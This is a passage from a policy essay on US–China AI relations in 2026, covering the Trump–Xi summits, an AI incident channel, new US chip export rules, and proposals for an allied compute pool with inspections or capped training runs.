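Trump and Xi have met three times this year. After the May meeting in Beijing, the two governments set up boards to manage trade and investment. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes the boards as a way to bargain over less sensitive goods, excluding AI and advanced chips. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) describes long-term cooperation on AI as promising.

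AI featured more prominently in Xi's September visit to Washington. Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that they left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthrough from the summit, but notes that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

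The United States tightened its chip controls in November, just before Trump and Xi met again. The Commerce Department issued a new rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The rule aims to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting in Shenzhen.

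Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI should have at least minimal guardrails, but Trump said they had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Neither government has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

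These agreements could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent from one country accidentally attacked a power grid in the other, a working channel would let the first government explain before the second retaliated. But they do not limit how large a model either country may train, how fast, or with how many chips. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

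The two governments are thus treating accidents as a shared problem while competing over chips. A compute pool would require them to share the chips themselves. The export controls might still help safety by extending the American lead, which would leave more room for caution. But they also give China a reason to expect the worst from an American victory, and to build a chip industry that would be hard to monitor under any future agreement.

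### What would draw an outsider in

Canada's entry into EuroHPC was easy because it gained access to good machines and remained free to build or rent others. A pool with so few obligations can grow quickly, but its growth does not restrain anyone. If the United States enforced the terms of the draft letter, Pax Silica would carry more obligations, and countries such as Kazakhstan would have to choose a side. The new licensing rule may push some other countries away from the United States. Malaysia and Brazil, which are in neither superpower's camp, now face extra paperwork to buy chips because the United States fears that the chips will reach China.

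The United States has no obvious reason to join a European pool. It does not need 11,400 more chips, and its companies can hire European researchers directly. American chips depend on equipment and materials from European, Japanese and South Korean firms, but Brookings advises against using these as leverage, because that would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. A European pool would have a better chance of influencing American labs by developing safety tests that the labs found useful.

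An allied pool could offer China better chips in return for inspections. China might want them, because the best Nvidia model it can buy under licence, the H200, is a generation behind. But Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China tries to build its own supply, even though he thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, the Chinese government may care more about whether a supplier can cut it off than about getting the fastest chip today. The United States restricted sales of an older chip, the H20, in 2025 and later reversed the decision, which will not have reassured the Chinese government. The offer would be more attractive if China received several years' supply in advance, but the allies would then lose most of their power to punish a breach.

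The allies would find it harder to take back a share in the profits if they put it in a treaty, but a small share would not achieve much. Between two equal blocs with an enmity of 1, safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.56 if each held 10% of the other's prize. China would also want a say in the rules. Britain joined the European Community in 1973 on terms others had written, but it was joining friends. China is unlikely to join a pool designed to keep the founders ahead of it unless it can renegotiate the founding terms.

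The allies could instead offer to cap their own training runs for as long as China accepted the same cap, and to let Chinese inspectors check the largest allied data centres. China would benefit from knowing that the other bloc was holding back, even without a vote, a copy of the weights or any American chips. The allies would risk leaks, and if the inspectors found that the two sides were nearly level, both might be tempted to break the cap and try to pull ahead. They would also have to bind their own companies before asking China to bind its own. Trump opposes strong regulation of AI, so the present American government is unlikely to make that offer.
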